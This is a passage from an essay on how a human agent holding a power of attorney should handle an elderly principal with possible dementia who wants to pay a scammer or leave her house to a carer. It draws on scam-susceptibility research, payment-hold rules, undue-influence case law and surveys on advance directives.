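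Willingness to pay a scammer may still be an early warning of dementia. Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia* describes a study, led by the neuropsychologist Patricia Boyle, of 935 older people without dementia. They answered five questions about matters such as their willingness to listen to sales pitches, then took cognitive tests every year for about six years. By the end, 152 had developed Alzheimer's dementia and 255 had mild cognitive impairment.

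Rush University says that people with low scam awareness had twice the risk of those with high awareness. Rapaport, reporting on the same study, gives a 56% higher risk of Alzheimer's and a 47% higher risk of mild impairment. The figures may compare different degrees of awareness, and the lower ones are safer to rely on. The researchers also autopsied 264 participants who died, and found more of the brain changes typical of Alzheimer's in those who had been less alert to scams. An earlier Rush paper, *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons*, similarly found that among 334 people with no diagnosed impairment, those whose thinking had declined faster over roughly the previous five and a half years were more susceptible to scams.

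*The Financial Presentation of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, 2020) linked Medicare claims to twenty years of credit data for more than 80,000 older Americans in single households. Missed payments and poor credit ratings became more common up to six years before a dementia diagnosis. The same pattern did not appear before several other illnesses, so old age and poor health probably don't explain it.

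The average changes in credit scores are small, however. In *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders*, scores three to five and a half years before diagnosis were 1 to 3.3 points below their starting level, and scores in the final year were 5.3 to 7.3 points below it. The cut-offs for prime and subprime scores are 40 points apart. An average may include a few people whose finances have collapsed, but a family can't conclude anything about their own mother from a seven-point fall. The loss of wealth is easier to notice. *The WALLET Study* cites research in which people with significant memory loss over four years lost about $30,000 more than people without it.

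Boyle told the Associated Press (2019) that people who make such mistakes will not necessarily develop dementia, but that the mistakes are a reason to ask whether they need help. That seems right, so if Ruth nearly pays a scammer, her agent should look for unpaid bills and suggest that she see a doctor. It is also a good time to discuss limits on her accounts, because she may still have the capacity to agree to them.

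### What can an agent with a power of attorney do?

Ruth's agent can decline to send the money, since Ruth can't reasonably expect anyone to help a thief rob her. But declining may achieve very little if the agent does nothing else, because Ruth keeps authority over her accounts and can still ring the bank, write a cheque or read out her card number. Scammers often push victims to act alone, as Isay's caller did.

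To protect the savings, the agent has to limit what Ruth can do with the money by herself. If the power covers banking, the agent can ask the bank to lower her daily limit, block transfers abroad and send an alert about any large payment. Or the agent can move most of the money to a separate account and leave Ruth enough for ordinary spending. While she has capacity, these steps need her agreement, and she can reverse them or revoke the power. Once she loses capacity, the agent can act without her consent, but the bank may keep accepting her instructions until someone tells it about her condition.

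If that fails, the agent can ask a court to appoint a conservator, who takes legal control of Ruth's property. This is slow and expensive, and Ruth loses control over far more than one payment. It makes sense if she keeps finding ways to pay, but it would be an extreme response to a single phone call.

### Temporary holds and trusted contacts

A bank or broker can sometimes stop a payment that the agent cannot. It may place a temporary hold, which delays the payment while someone checks it. It may also call a trusted contact, a person the customer has named for the firm to reach if something looks wrong. The contact gets no authority over the account, so the customer gives up much less control by naming one than by signing a power of attorney.

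Rule 4512 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) requires American brokerage firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, and Rule 2165 allows them to hold a payment if they reasonably believe someone is exploiting the customer. In January 2026, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* proposed allowing longer holds and adding a five-day "speed bump" for customers of any age. The proposal that FINRA (2026) filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in August extended the speed bump to ten business days.

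| Rule | Whom it covers | Longest delay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2165 | Brokerage customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults with an impairment | 55 business days | In force, with a proposal for 145 |
| FINRA Rule 2166 | Brokerage customers aged 18 or over | 10 business days | Proposed in August 2026 |
| Financial Exploitation Prevention Act | Mutual fund investors aged 65 or over, and adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their interests | 25 business days, or longer if a court or state regulator approves | Passed both houses of Congress in 2026 |
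| UK Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 | People paying in sterling within the UK | Four business days | In force since October 2024 |

The House passed the mutual fund bill by 414 votes to 2 in June (House Republican Cloakroom, *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 25, 2026*, 2026), and the Senate approved it unanimously on 18 November. The bill would let funds that opt in hold a withdrawal for 15 business days, and for another 10 if they confirm exploitation (Almazora, *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*, 2026). It is not among the five bills that the White House's *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834* (2026) lists as signed by President Trump on 2 December.

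None of the three American measures in the table would cover a wire from Ruth's ordinary bank account, although some states also let banks delay suspicious payments. The British rules would cover such a payment if it stayed within the UK. They let a bank delay a payment when it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, but the bank must tell the customer about the delay.

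How long a hold should last depends on the case. For a call like Ruth's, a day or two is often enough to ring the real bank and let the panic pass. Exploitation by a relative or carer takes much longer to investigate. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*, reports that adult protective services told FINRA some investigations last more than a year. Chris Iacovella of the American Securities Association objected to "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong. He has a point, because a hold of 145 business days lasts 29 weeks. For a woman of 85 who wants to help her granddaughter buy a flat, that is close to a refusal. FINRA's proposal would allow the longest holds only while the firm keeps following up with the authorities and still reasonably believes the exploitation is continuing.

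The evidence that payment holds work is mostly indirect. Since 2024 the FBI has been contacting people during cryptocurrency investment scams. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI has notified more than 8,000 victims and reduced their losses by over $500 million, or about $60,000 each. That estimate must depend on a guess about how much more they would have paid. Still, it suggests that many victims stop paying once someone credible tells them about the scam, and a hold gives someone time to do so. The estimate doesn't show how many customers send the money anyway when a hold ends.

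Most investors have not named a trusted contact. Almazora reports that 42% had done so in 2024, up from 38% in 2021. Nearly half of those without one said they would be willing to name one if asked, so firms could get many more investors to do so just by asking. FINRA also wants to let firms use the term "emergency contact", which more people recognise. If the contact is the person exploiting the customer, though, calling the contact will make things worse.

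### Hold or refuse?

Suppose Ruth asks her agent to send $20,000, and the agent thinks the recipient is a fraudster with probability *p*. Let *T* be the loss if the payment is fraudulent, here $20,000. Let *D* be the cost of delaying a genuine payment, say $200 for late fees and inconvenience.

Paying at once has an expected cost of *pT*. If a hold always exposes a fraud in time, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*D*, because the delay does harm only when the payment is genuine. So a hold is better than paying when

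*p* > *D* / (*T* + *D*) = 200 / 20,200, or about 1%.

Suppose one of 101 payments is fraudulent. Holding them all costs $200 for each of the 100 genuine payments, or $20,000 in total, the same amount the fraud would have cost.

Permanently refusing does more harm when the payment is genuine, because Ruth might lose a deposit or go without a new roof. If that harm is as bad as losing $20,000 to a fraudster, refusing is the better choice only when *p*, the probability of fraud, is above 50%.

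However, an agent who can hold the payment should compare refusing with holding. A hold that exposed every fraud would always be better than refusing, since a short delay does less harm than never paying. Refusing is worth considering because holds sometimes miss frauds. Suppose a hold exposes half of all frauds, and the agent pays whenever it exposes nothing. Then holding is better than paying at once if *p* is above about 2%, and refusing is better than holding only if *p* is above about 66%.

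Ruth's caller is well past that point, because real banks don't ask customers to wire their savings elsewhere to keep them safe. Her agent should refuse to send the money, then call the bank with her. If she had asked to pay a $20,000 bill from a roofer the family had never heard of, *p* might be 5%, and the agent should hold the payment for a day and check that the roofer exists.

The calculation depends on the $200 figure, which leaves out any harm to Ruth's dignity. Many people would find it humiliating to have a son question how they spend their own money. If each false alarm hurts her as much as losing $2,000 would, the threshold for a hold rises from 1% to 9%.

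Repeated false alarms also make later holds more harmful and less likely to work. An agent who holds every payment at the 1% threshold will stop Ruth about a hundred times for each fraud. Long before the hundredth, she may have stopped believing the warnings or started hiding payments from the agent. One remedy is to leave small payments alone. If delay still costs $200, holding a $200 payment is worthwhile only if fraud is more likely than not.

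The value of *T* can also be misleading. Losing $20,000 is far worse for Ruth if it is all she has than if she has half a million, and at her age she can't earn it back. In Britain the loss may be smaller than it looks. Since October 2024, banks there have had to refund most victims of this kind of fraud up to £85,000 when the payment stays within the country.

### When she knows the truth and still wants to pay

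A hold on the payment gives Ruth time to learn that she is being scammed. In some scams, the victim learns this and still wants to pay. Romance scammers spend weeks or months building an affectionate relationship, usually online, before asking for money. People over 60 reported losing $584 million to romance and similar confidence scams in 2025, according to HousingWire, up by half from AARP's figure of $389 million for 2024. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, puts the total for all ages at $929 million, so most of the reported losses fell on older people. Congress sent a Romance Scam Prevention Act to the president in October 2026 (*Four House Bills Presented to the President*, 2026).

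Suppose Ruth has exchanged messages for four months with "Daniel", who says he is an engineer working abroad and needs $20,000 for an operation. Her agent shows her that his photographs belong to somebody else and that the hospital has no record of him. Ruth reads this and tells the agent to send the money anyway.

The agent should ask her why she still wants to pay. If she answers, "You're wrong about him," she still has a false belief. She wants to help a man who loves her, and the payment won't do that, because he doesn't exist. Mill's argument still applies, but it fits less well than before, because the agent has already warned her and would now be overruling her judgment of the evidence. Much depends on why she rejects the warning. If dementia prevents her from keeping the facts in mind long enough to weigh them, she lacks capacity for this decision. But people without dementia also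 refuse to believe bad news about someone they love, and the law lets them make unwise decisions.

Or she may say, "Perhaps he isn't who he says he is. But he writes to me every morning, and nobody else does." This answer is much harder for the agent, because Ruth may understand the situation quite well and be paying for company. The payment then doesn't obviously defeat her present aim, so the agent again faces the conflict between her earlier and present wishes. She now looks forward to the messages, though ten years ago she was thrifty and would have been appalled at paying for them.

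The agent still has two strong reasons to refuse if she lacks capacity. First, the payment probably won't buy what she wants, because Daniel will ask again and will stop writing once the money runs out. By then she will have lost both her morning messages and the savings that pay for her care. Second, Daniel created the attachment to get the money. That is undue influence, and it gives the agent good reason to discount her wish to pay him, however sincere it has become.

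If Ruth has capacity, the agent should explain both reasons to her plainly and ask what she thinks will happen when the savings are gone. The agent can also decline to send the money personally. But if she understands the answer and still wants to pay, the agent has no good reason to lock her out of her account. Her neighbour is free to spend $20,000 on a cruise with people who only pretend to like him, and Ruth's diagnosis alone does not give her less freedom than he has. Daniel's influence is a reason to delay the payment, report him and have someone independent talk to her, but a weak reason to take over her finances while she can still manage them.

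An agent who refuses to pay should also help fill Ruth's empty mornings. *Financial Mistakes and Exploitation in Dementia* (Smith, 2026) introduces an interview in which neuropsychologist Duke Han explains how strong social connections can protect people from bad financial decisions. The link could partly run the other way, since people whose thinking is still clear may find it easier to keep their friends. But a daily phone call from a grandchild costs almost nothing and would give Ruth some of what she was trying to buy.

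The agent also does not have to prevent every payment. If Ruth had her own card with a $300 monthly limit and sent Daniel all of it, he would get $3,600 a year but would not have access to her savings.

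## What should an agent do when the principal wants to change a will?

Ruth's agent can refuse to wire money to a scammer because the payment would go against what Ruth wants. That reason usually doesn't apply when she asks to leave her house to her carer. A new will takes effect only at her death, so it can't leave her short of money for her care or put her out of her home. If the change is a mistake, her children bear the loss.

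Ruth may also have a good reason for the change. Perhaps the carer has sat up with her through two winters, or she has quarrelled with her son. The law lets people leave their property unwisely or unkindly, so the agent's opinion about who deserves the house should not matter. The agent needs to find out whether Ruth is able to make a will and whether the wish is her own.

### Unable to manage money, able to make a will

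Most common-law countries still rely on the test for capacity to make a will from *Banks v. Goodfellow*, an English case of 1870. John Banks had been in an asylum in 1841, and for years afterwards he believed that evil spirits and a dead man named Featherstone Alexander were pursuing him. In 1863 he left his property to the niece who lived with him. The Queen's Bench upheld the will because Banks understood what he was doing and his delusions had no bearing on who should inherit.

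Under the test, a person making a will must understand what a will does, the extent of what she owns, and who has a claim on her. No disorder of the mind may "poison his affections", and no delusion may change who inherits. *Test for Capacity to Execute Will* lists a 2007 case in which a judge rejected the last two wills of a man with a delusional disorder, one of which left everything to the Conservative Party.

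Someone who can't manage her money may still be able to make a will. The judgment in *Banks* quotes an American judge who thought a man might be able to make a will but unable to negotiate a sale. The judge reasoned that most people have thought about who should inherit at several points in their lives, so the question is familiar to them, while a new piece of business is not. Ruth may be unable to recognize a fraudulent phone call and still know that she has a house, some savings and two children. Her agent therefore can't treat the wire transfer as proof that she is unable to make a will.

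She does have to be able to keep her children in mind while thinking about the carer. Another judgment quoted in *Banks* concerned a dying man who left everything to his second wife. The judges warned that a very weak person may be able to think only of whoever is in front of him.

The phrase about poisoned affections matters when illness has changed someone's values. If dementia has turned Ruth against her children, her will may fail even though she can explain it clearly. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), a report by the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, proposes using the Mental Capacity Act's general test of capacity for wills instead. The Commission thinks that someone whose illness has altered her feelings and values might pass this test after failing the old one. The new test could be harder for others, such as someone who can't grasp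 a will's indirect consequences. The Commission expects different results only for people at the margins of capacity, but for some of them the change would favour the present request over the earlier wish.

Toomey (2021), in *As Long As I'm Me*, would move the law in the opposite direction. Toomey argues that property belongs to a particular person, so whether someone with dementia is still the person who owned it matters more than how well she can reason. Ruth might then be free to change her will if she were muddled but recognisably herself, but might not be if she were clear-headed with a wholly new character. Toomey admits that in the second case Ruth could be left with rights she has no practical way to use. A solicitor would also find this test hard to apply in an hour's meeting.

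Once Ruth can't pass the legal test at all, her last valid will stands, because revoking a will also requires capacity. Her present request has less force here than in health care, where several American states let an incapacitated patient block a treatment by objecting to it.

### When does persuasion become undue influence?

A case much like Ruth's reached the English courts after Anna Rea died in 2016, aged 85. The Court of Appeal's *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024) describes how her daughter Rita moved in after Anna's heart attack in 2009 and became her main carer. In 2015 Anna made a will leaving Rita the house. Her previous will, from 1986, had divided everything equally among Rita and her three brothers.

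Rita made the appointment with the solicitor and, because Anna insisted, sat in on the first meeting. Anna said her sons did not care for her. This worried the solicitor, who asked Anna's doctor to assess her capacity. The doctor asked Anna about her other children and whether anyone was pressuring her, then checked her medical records before completing the form. The solicitor saw Anna again without Rita, and Anna changed part of the draft to split what was left after the house among all four children.

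The brothers argued that Anna lacked capacity, that she did not know and approve what was in the will, that Rita had coerced her, and that Rita had turned her against them with lies. A judge rejected every argument except coercion and struck down the will. The Court of Appeal then restored it (*Will struck out for undue influence is restored on appeal at EWCA*, Today's Wills and Probate). By then the family had spent over six years in litigation and gone through two trials.

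In English wills law, undue influence means coercion. A carer may remind Ruth of her past help, and may even plead poverty, but she may not wear Ruth down until Ruth gives in for the sake of peace. The judgment in *Rea* quotes a Victorian judge who said that a person making a will "may be led but not driven". The frailer the person, the less pressure it takes to amount to coercion, and another judge told a jury that merely talking to someone near death could be enough.

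Whoever challenges the will has to prove that coercion was more likely than not, and showing that the carer had power over Ruth isn't enough without evidence that she used it. Judges can rely on circumstantial evidence, but Lord Justice Newey wrote in *Rea* that they will commonly be right to start from the view that coercion is improbable, because people hoping to inherit are more likely to rely on affection or gratitude. That seems right about relatives in general, but it is less reassuring when a woman with dementia depends on one person for every meal.

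Some challenges to wills succeed. The Gazette's *Wills and undue influence* describes a Mrs Jones, who signed a will without the involvement of a lawyer or doctor. Ceri Jones distanced her from her family, friends and social workers, both before and after she signed. The judge found that Ceri had overcome Mrs Jones's free will without convincing her.

The Law Commission thinks such cases are too hard to prove, because the pressure usually happens in private and the main witness is dead. It would let a court infer undue influence when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it, such as the carer's relationship with Ruth and the carer's part in arranging the will. The carer would then have to show that Ruth had decided freely.

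California already goes further. Under Public.Law's *Probate Code section 21380*, a court presumes fraud or undue influence when a dependent adult leaves something to a care custodian in a document signed while the carer is working for them, or within 90 days before or after. The carer can keep the gift only by disproving this with "clear and convincing evidence", and must pay the costs of the case if that attempt fails, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Probate Code*. If the gift is to the person who drafted the document, no evidence can overcome the presumption. Unpaid carers who had a personal relationship with the giver are exempt, though the law firm Severson reports a ruling that free room and board counts as pay.

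Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the carer coerced Ruth. In England today, the gift stands. It would probably stand under the Law Commission's proposal too, since the judge still thinks it more likely that Ruth decided freely. In California it fails, because a 60% chance of innocence is well short of clear and convincing evidence. The Commission's proposal would matter most when only the carer knows what happened, because she could no longer keep the gift by saying nothing.

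California treats carers like the lawyers who draft wills because both have unusual opportunities to shape a document that benefits them. The California Law Revision Commission (2008) reviewed the earlier version of this law, which called them "disqualified persons". The rule burdens honest carers and the people who want to thank them. The judges in *Banks* counted "faithful service" among the claims a person might properly recognise. They also quoted an American judge's remark that control over an inheritance helps old people get the attention they need, though that attention can include manipulation. A presumption that a carer can rebut seems a fair compromise for paid carers, provided Ruth's lawyer collects the necessary evidence while she is alive.

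### A wedding can revoke a will

In England and Wales, marriage automatically cancels an existing will. The spouse then inherits most or all of the estate unless the person makes a new will. The Law Commission points out that marrying requires less capacity than making a will, so Ruth could marry her carer, lose the will that favoured her children, and be unable to replace it. Marriage would cancel her will even if she lacked the capacity to marry. The Commission believes that people may be exploiting this rule through "predatory marriage", and recommends abolishing the rule. An agent who doubts that Ruth understands a planned wedding should therefore tell the registrar before the ceremony.

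None of these proposals is law. In *Government response to the Law Commission report*, the minister responsible, Sackman, welcomed the report when it came out in May 2025. Foot Anstey's *Making a will in the 21st century* gave May 2026 as the deadline for a full reply. Westminster Brief's *Modernising Wills* (2026) records that in June 2026 she told the Commons that the case for ending the marriage rule was "well evidenced" but made no commitment. In October, a House of Lords committee complained about the delay. Rose's *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* (2026) reported on 25 November that Sackman had promised a formal response "as soon as possible". English courts still apply the *Banks* test and the Wills Act 1837.

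### What may the agent do?

An agent can't make or revoke Ruth's will for her, but can easily defeat it in other ways. Suppose her will divides everything between her two children, and she owns a $300,000 house and a $200,000 retirement account. If the pension company's form names the carer as beneficiary, the carer gets the $200,000 regardless of the will. If Ruth also signs the house over to the carer, the children inherit almost nothing, even though the will hasn't changed.

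American statutes restrict what an agent may do here. The *South Carolina Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, one state's version of the model statute, allows an agent to perform certain acts only if the power of attorney expressly authorizes them.

| Act | May Ruth's agent do it in South Carolina? |
|---|---|
| Make or revoke her will | No |
| Give away her property | Only with express authority |
| Change who receives her pension or life insurance | Only with express authority |
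| Add a joint owner who inherits the account | Only with express authority |
| Create or change a trust | Only with express authority |
| Sell her house to pay for care | Yes, if the power covers real property |

Even with express authority, an agent should be slower to help with a lifetime gift than with a will. If Ruth gives the carer her house now, she can't sell it later to pay for a nursing home, and the carer could ask her to leave. The gift could harm Ruth herself, as the wire transfer would. English courts are also more willing to find undue influence in lifetime gifts than in wills, and may presume it when someone makes a large, puzzling gift to a person she trusts and depends on.

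Selling property can also disrupt the gifts in a will. If Ruth leaves the house to her carer and the agent sells it, the carer may get nothing. The South Carolina statute requires an agent to try to preserve any estate plan the agent knows about, as long as this is consistent with the principal's best interest, including her need for maintenance. So if Ruth has enough in other investments to pay for her care, the agent should usually spend those first. But the duty gives the agent no right to protect an old will against a new one, because Ruth can change her estate plan while she has capacity.

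The agent also shouldn't keep Ruth from seeing a lawyer, whether by cancelling appointments or by refusing to pay the bill. If she has capacity, blocking the meeting takes away a decision that belongs to her. If she lacks it, a careful lawyer will probably notice and decline to prepare the will, so the agent gains little by blocking the meeting.

Hilborne (2026), in *Elderly client "did not understand" change solicitor made to will*, reports a judge's criticism of a solicitor who failed to make sure that a man with Parkinson's disease understood a change to his instructions. To help avoid this, the agent can find a lawyer who often works with people with dementia and has no connection with the carer or the children, and can ask for a medical assessment close to the day of signing. A judge may have to decide years later what Ruth understood when she signed, and notes made that week are far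 better evidence than her relatives' memories. English solicitors already have a "Golden Rule" on when to get a doctor's opinion, and the Law Commission wants to replace it with a fuller code of practice.

Delaying a change to a will needs more care than delaying a suspicious payment. A temporary hold on a genuine payment may cost Ruth a late fee, but if she loses capacity while her agent puts off the lawyer, she can never change her will. If she has a one-in-five chance of losing capacity within a year, making her wait a year carries a one-in-five chance of preventing the change permanently.

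### When the agent is an heir

If Ruth's son is her agent and expects to inherit half of a $300,000 house, her new will would cost him $150,000. He may also be the first to notice that the carer listens in on her phone calls. His suspicions could be correct, but his financial interest makes him the wrong person to act on them alone.

Under the South Carolina statute, an agent who isn't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant can't use a power of attorney to give himself her property unless the document says otherwise. This stops a carer who is also the agent, but not a son with express authority to make gifts. The son must still act loyally and avoid conflicts that would impair his impartiality. The statute also lets Ruth's children and her carer ask a court to review what he has done.

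An agent who stands to lose from the change should tell the lawyer so, and ask a co-agent or someone else with no share in the estate to handle the arrangements. Neither he nor the carer should sit in on the meetings. If he suspects abuse, he should report what he has seen, with dates, to adult protective services.

Even a helpful agent can end up with a conflict of interest. Tolson, the agent who collected John Banks's rents, brought a lawyer at Banks's request. At the same meeting, Tolson became an executor of the will and agreed to a seven-year lease of Banks's cottages, at a rent slightly below what they brought in. Banks had suggested the lease himself, and it may have been a fair bargain. But an agent today would be wise to arrange any business of his own with the principal on another day, through a different lawyer.

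### Ruth's request with the carer in the room

Suppose the carer calls a lawyer she knows, drives Ruth to the office and sits beside her at every meeting. When the lawyer asks Ruth about her children, she looks at the carer before answering. None of this proves coercion. Rita Rea also made the appointment and attended the first meeting, but Anna Rea later saw her solicitor without Rita. Nobody has heard what Ruth says when the carer isn't there.

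The agent should arrange that conversation with an independent lawyer soon, and book a taxi so that the carer doesn't have to drive. The lawyer should ask Ruth to name her family and say what she wants each of them to have, which tests more than asking "Do you want her to have the house?" If Ruth is wrong about her children's visits, the lawyer should correct her, then ask again a week or two later.

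Ruth might say of her carer, "She'll leave if I don't." In that case the lawyer shouldn't prepare the will. Ruth also needs a different carer, because the threat will continue as long as she depends on this one. The agent should report the threat and look for a replacement. If the carer won't let anyone see Ruth alone, the agent should report that too.

Despite the agent's efforts, Ruth may sign a will at the kitchen table with only the carer's friends as witnesses. The agent can't revoke it, but the lawyer can offer Ruth another private meeting, where she could revoke it herself if she has capacity. The agent should keep a record of who was present and what Ruth said, since her children may need it in court.

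### Ruth's request after a year of saying it alone

Now suppose Ruth raises the subject herself with her doctor in January, then with a lawyer in April and an old friend in the autumn, each time without the carer present. She can't manage her bank account any more. But she knows that she owns a house, that she has two children and that they were expecting to inherit it. She says that both children own their homes, and that the carer rents a room and has been good to her.

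The carer could have spent the year telling her lies, so the lawyer should check her reasons even though the wish looks settled. If her children do own their homes and she doesn't believe anything false about them, her wish is probably her own. If she also thinks that her son is poisoning her tea, the will may fail the *Banks* test, because a delusion may have turned her against him. Growing fond of a carer who is kind to her every day is not a delusion, even if they would never have met without her dementia.

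If the doctor agrees that Ruth has capacity, the agent should help her sign the will promptly, with the carer out of the room. Her earlier plan to leave the house to her children no longer applies. The lawyer can mention other ways to thank the carer, such as a sum of money or the right to live in the house for a few years, but she is free to turn them down.

Her son may tell her that he is hurt. The law allows him to appeal to her affection, just as it allows the carer to. But he also controls her money, so he should say it once and then pay the lawyer's bill from her account.

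## What do people say they would want?

Ruth never said what should happen if dementia changed her mind, so her agent has to guess. Researchers have asked people who are still lucid versions of that question. The answers suggest what an agent might assume when a principal left no instruction, although most of the questions concern medical care.

### Deciding for yourself and for someone else

*New Evidence on Dementia, Identity, and Decision-Making* (Toomey, 2022) describes an experiment by Brian Earp, Ivar Hannikainen and two colleagues that closely follows Dworkin's example of Margo. Participants read about Robin, who had lost capacity through dementia but seemed happy, and now had a fatal but easily treatable disease. Some read that she had signed a directive refusing treatment in this situation, while others read only about her lifelong values. The researchers asked whether doctors should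 treat Robin and whether she was still her "true self", meaning the person she really is deep down.

The directive affected both answers. But people who thought Robin was still her true self generally wanted her treated. Those who thought she wasn't were divided, and more of them deferred to the directive. The philosophers argue the opposite, that a directive loses its authority over someone who has become a different person. Toomey suggests that participants may have presumed that if Robin was still herself, she had changed her mind.

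Robin never asked for anything, but *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives* (Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which the patient makes a present request. The researchers asked 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51 to imagine themselves, a close friend or a stranger as the patient. Depending on who the patient was, participants first said whether they would want treatment for a fatal illness after serious cognitive decline, guessed what their friend would want, or read what the stranger wanted. They then watched a 30-second time-lapse film representing the passing decades. Finally, they read that the patient, now in their seventies with Alzheimer's disease and generally unable to recognise relatives, wanted the opposite of that earlier preference.

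| Patient | Followed a later request for treatment | Followed a later refusal of treatment | Thought the patient was still their true self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% | 75% (request), 59% (refusal) |
| Close friend | 77% | 63% | 70% (request), 62% (refusal) |
| The participant | 59% | 54% | 51% (request), 53% (refusal) |

Most participants followed the later wish in every version, even when they were the patient. They were less willing to set aside their own earlier wish than someone else's, but Young's (2024) summary for the British Psychological Society, *'What would they want?'*, wrongly gives the impression that they wanted their own earlier wish to prevail.

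That difference still matters to families who have to decide for a patient. When the earlier wish was to refuse treatment, 41% of participants would have upheld their own refusal, but only 23% would have upheld a friend's. Toomey and colleagues warn that agents who try to decide as the patient would have (substituted judgment) may underestimate how often the patient would have wanted the earlier wish followed. Knowing the patient well didn't seem to help much, since participants answered almost the same way for friends as for strangers.

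*A qualitative study of true self judgments, epistemic access, and medical decision-making* (2025) examined the reasons these participants gave. They appealed to direct knowledge of who they really were more often when deciding for themselves than for others. For others, they relied more on rules of thumb, such as presuming that a person authentically wants what she asks for. The participants' confidence about themselves may be misplaced, because half of them were 34 or younger and were predicting who they would be in their seventies.

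The experiment's main result is hard to interpret because the patients who asked for treatment were generally happy and those who refused it were generally depressed. Someone who cared only about the patient's present welfare would give the same answers as someone who thought present requests should be followed. A case in which a happy patient refused treatment would distinguish the two views.

The evidence about the true self is also weaker than it first looks. People who thought the patient was still their true self were more likely to grant a later request for treatment, whoever the patient was. For later refusals of treatment, this link appeared only when the patient was a stranger. Participants were also more likely to think the stranger was still her true self if she was happy than if she was unhappy. Some may have first decided that a happy woman should live, and concluded from this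 that she was still herself.

### How strictly should others follow instructions?

Toomey and colleagues didn't say that the earlier wish was in writing, because they didn't want people to think about legal duties. A written directive may carry much more weight. *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* reports a German survey about a directive that refused several treatments, including antibiotics for pneumonia, once the writer could no longer reliably recognise her family. Only 25% of respondents were unwilling to follow the refusal of pneumonia treatment. When the directive added that it applied even if the patient seemed content, the figure fell to 16.3%.

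Adding one sentence therefore persuaded about a third of the people who would otherwise have disobeyed, which supports Carter's advice to record the reasons for an instruction. In the American experiment, more than three-quarters overrode another person's earlier refusal. The difference probably has several causes, including that the American patients were asking to live, whereas the German survey mentioned no such request.

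Some people don't want their own instructions followed strictly. In a classic study, *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much leeway others should have to override that answer in the patient's best interests. Of these patients, 39% would give no leeway, 31% would give complete leeway, and the rest fell in between. They knew dialysis far better than most people know the treatments in their directives, but they were still guessing what dementia would be like.

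The closest later study concerns medical research. In *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013) asked 503 people aged 50 or over who lived near Ann Arbor, Michigan, whether they would want to take part in four imaginary dementia studies if they could no longer decide. The studies ranged from a lumbar puncture to experimental gene transfer. Between 57% and 71%, depending on the study, would let a close relative go against their answer. Most of these people chose "some" leeway, and no more than 16% of the whole sample chose "complete" leeway for any study.

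Of the people who wanted to take part, 74–81% would let a relative keep them out, but of those who didn't want to, only 36–43% would let a relative enrol them. They may have thought that being wrongly kept out was safer than being wrongly enrolled. People might also be more willing to let an agent block a gift they had planned than make one they had ruled out, but Kim and colleagues didn't ask about money.

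To test whether the answers were careless, the researchers assigned some participants to a day of expert talks and small-group discussion. Willingness to give leeway held steady or rose afterward. The sample may still have been unusual, since only 29% of the eligible people contacted agreed to join.

Letting a relative depart from earlier instructions is also different from wanting one's later requests followed. Ruth might trust her daughter to depart from an old instruction when it no longer makes sense, but still not want anyone to act on what Ruth herself says at 85.

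Families often use their own judgment about a patient's earlier wishes, whether or not anyone has given them that leeway. According to *Dying well with reduced agency*, a review of decisions in dementia, brain injury and frailty, relatives based their decisions more on how they thought the patient was doing than on wishes the patient had once expressed aloud. In one survey it covers, many more relatives and nurses than doctors said that advance decisions should always be respected. Yet relatives' satisfaction with end-of-life care depended more on trusting the doctor than on whether the care had followed the patient's wishes.

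### Wills and large gifts

The most useful evidence on property comes from Toomey's *How to End Our Stories* (2021). He surveyed 235 Americans over 62 online, none with a diagnosis of dementia, and interviewed 25 residents of retirement communities in Massachusetts. The survey asked which losses caused by dementia should trigger legal intervention before respondents could change their wills. In his main analysis, 83% chose losing the ability to recognise family and friends, 76% chose losing long-term memory, and only 31% chose losing their moral values.

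Toomey concludes that people want to keep their legal rights as long as their life story remains coherent, and uses this to support his view that identity should matter more than reasoning. But respondents' answers fit existing law better than he suggests, since 84% also chose at least one ability that he classes as purely cognitive, such as making connections between ideas. And a woman who can't recognise her children would have trouble passing the *Banks* test.

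The 83% figure also depends on which respondents Toomey counted. He excluded 53, of whom 49 had rejected the listed options and explained that they didn't want the government involved. He reasonably thought they had misread the question, which also covered relatives acting with legal authority. But excluding them may have removed the people most opposed to any interference. An earlier report on the same survey, *Seniors’ Perspectives on Dementia and Decision-Making* (Toomey, 2020), appears to count everyone and gives 64%.

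Either way, the answers give some support to Ruth's request about the house. If she still knows her children and remembers her life with them, most respondents would not treat a change in her values as a reason to stop her from changing her will.

Only 8% of respondents wanted to keep sole authority over large donations throughout dementia, compared with 16% for marriage and 22% for end-of-life care. The law tends to require more mental ability for more complex decisions, but Toomey found that people wanted to keep control of the most personal ones longest.

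For every kind of decision, the most popular choice was to decide with help from family and friends. Respondents disliked the option of having someone they trusted decide for them "even if I disagree". More of them preferred to lose the power to make the decision at all, which for a will means that the old will stands and for a donation means that the money stays where it is. These respondents may have trusted their own earlier arrangements more than an agent's judgment. But an agent can't leave everything as it is, because somebody still has to pay for Ruth's care.

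When Toomey asked what others should do about a will once the respondent had lost the abilities that mattered to them, 63% wanted a decision based on what they would have wanted when healthy (substituted judgment). Another 33% wanted whatever was best for their health or finances (best interests). Always using one standard would therefore go against the wishes of about a third of these people if it were substituted judgment, and nearly two-thirds if it were best interests.

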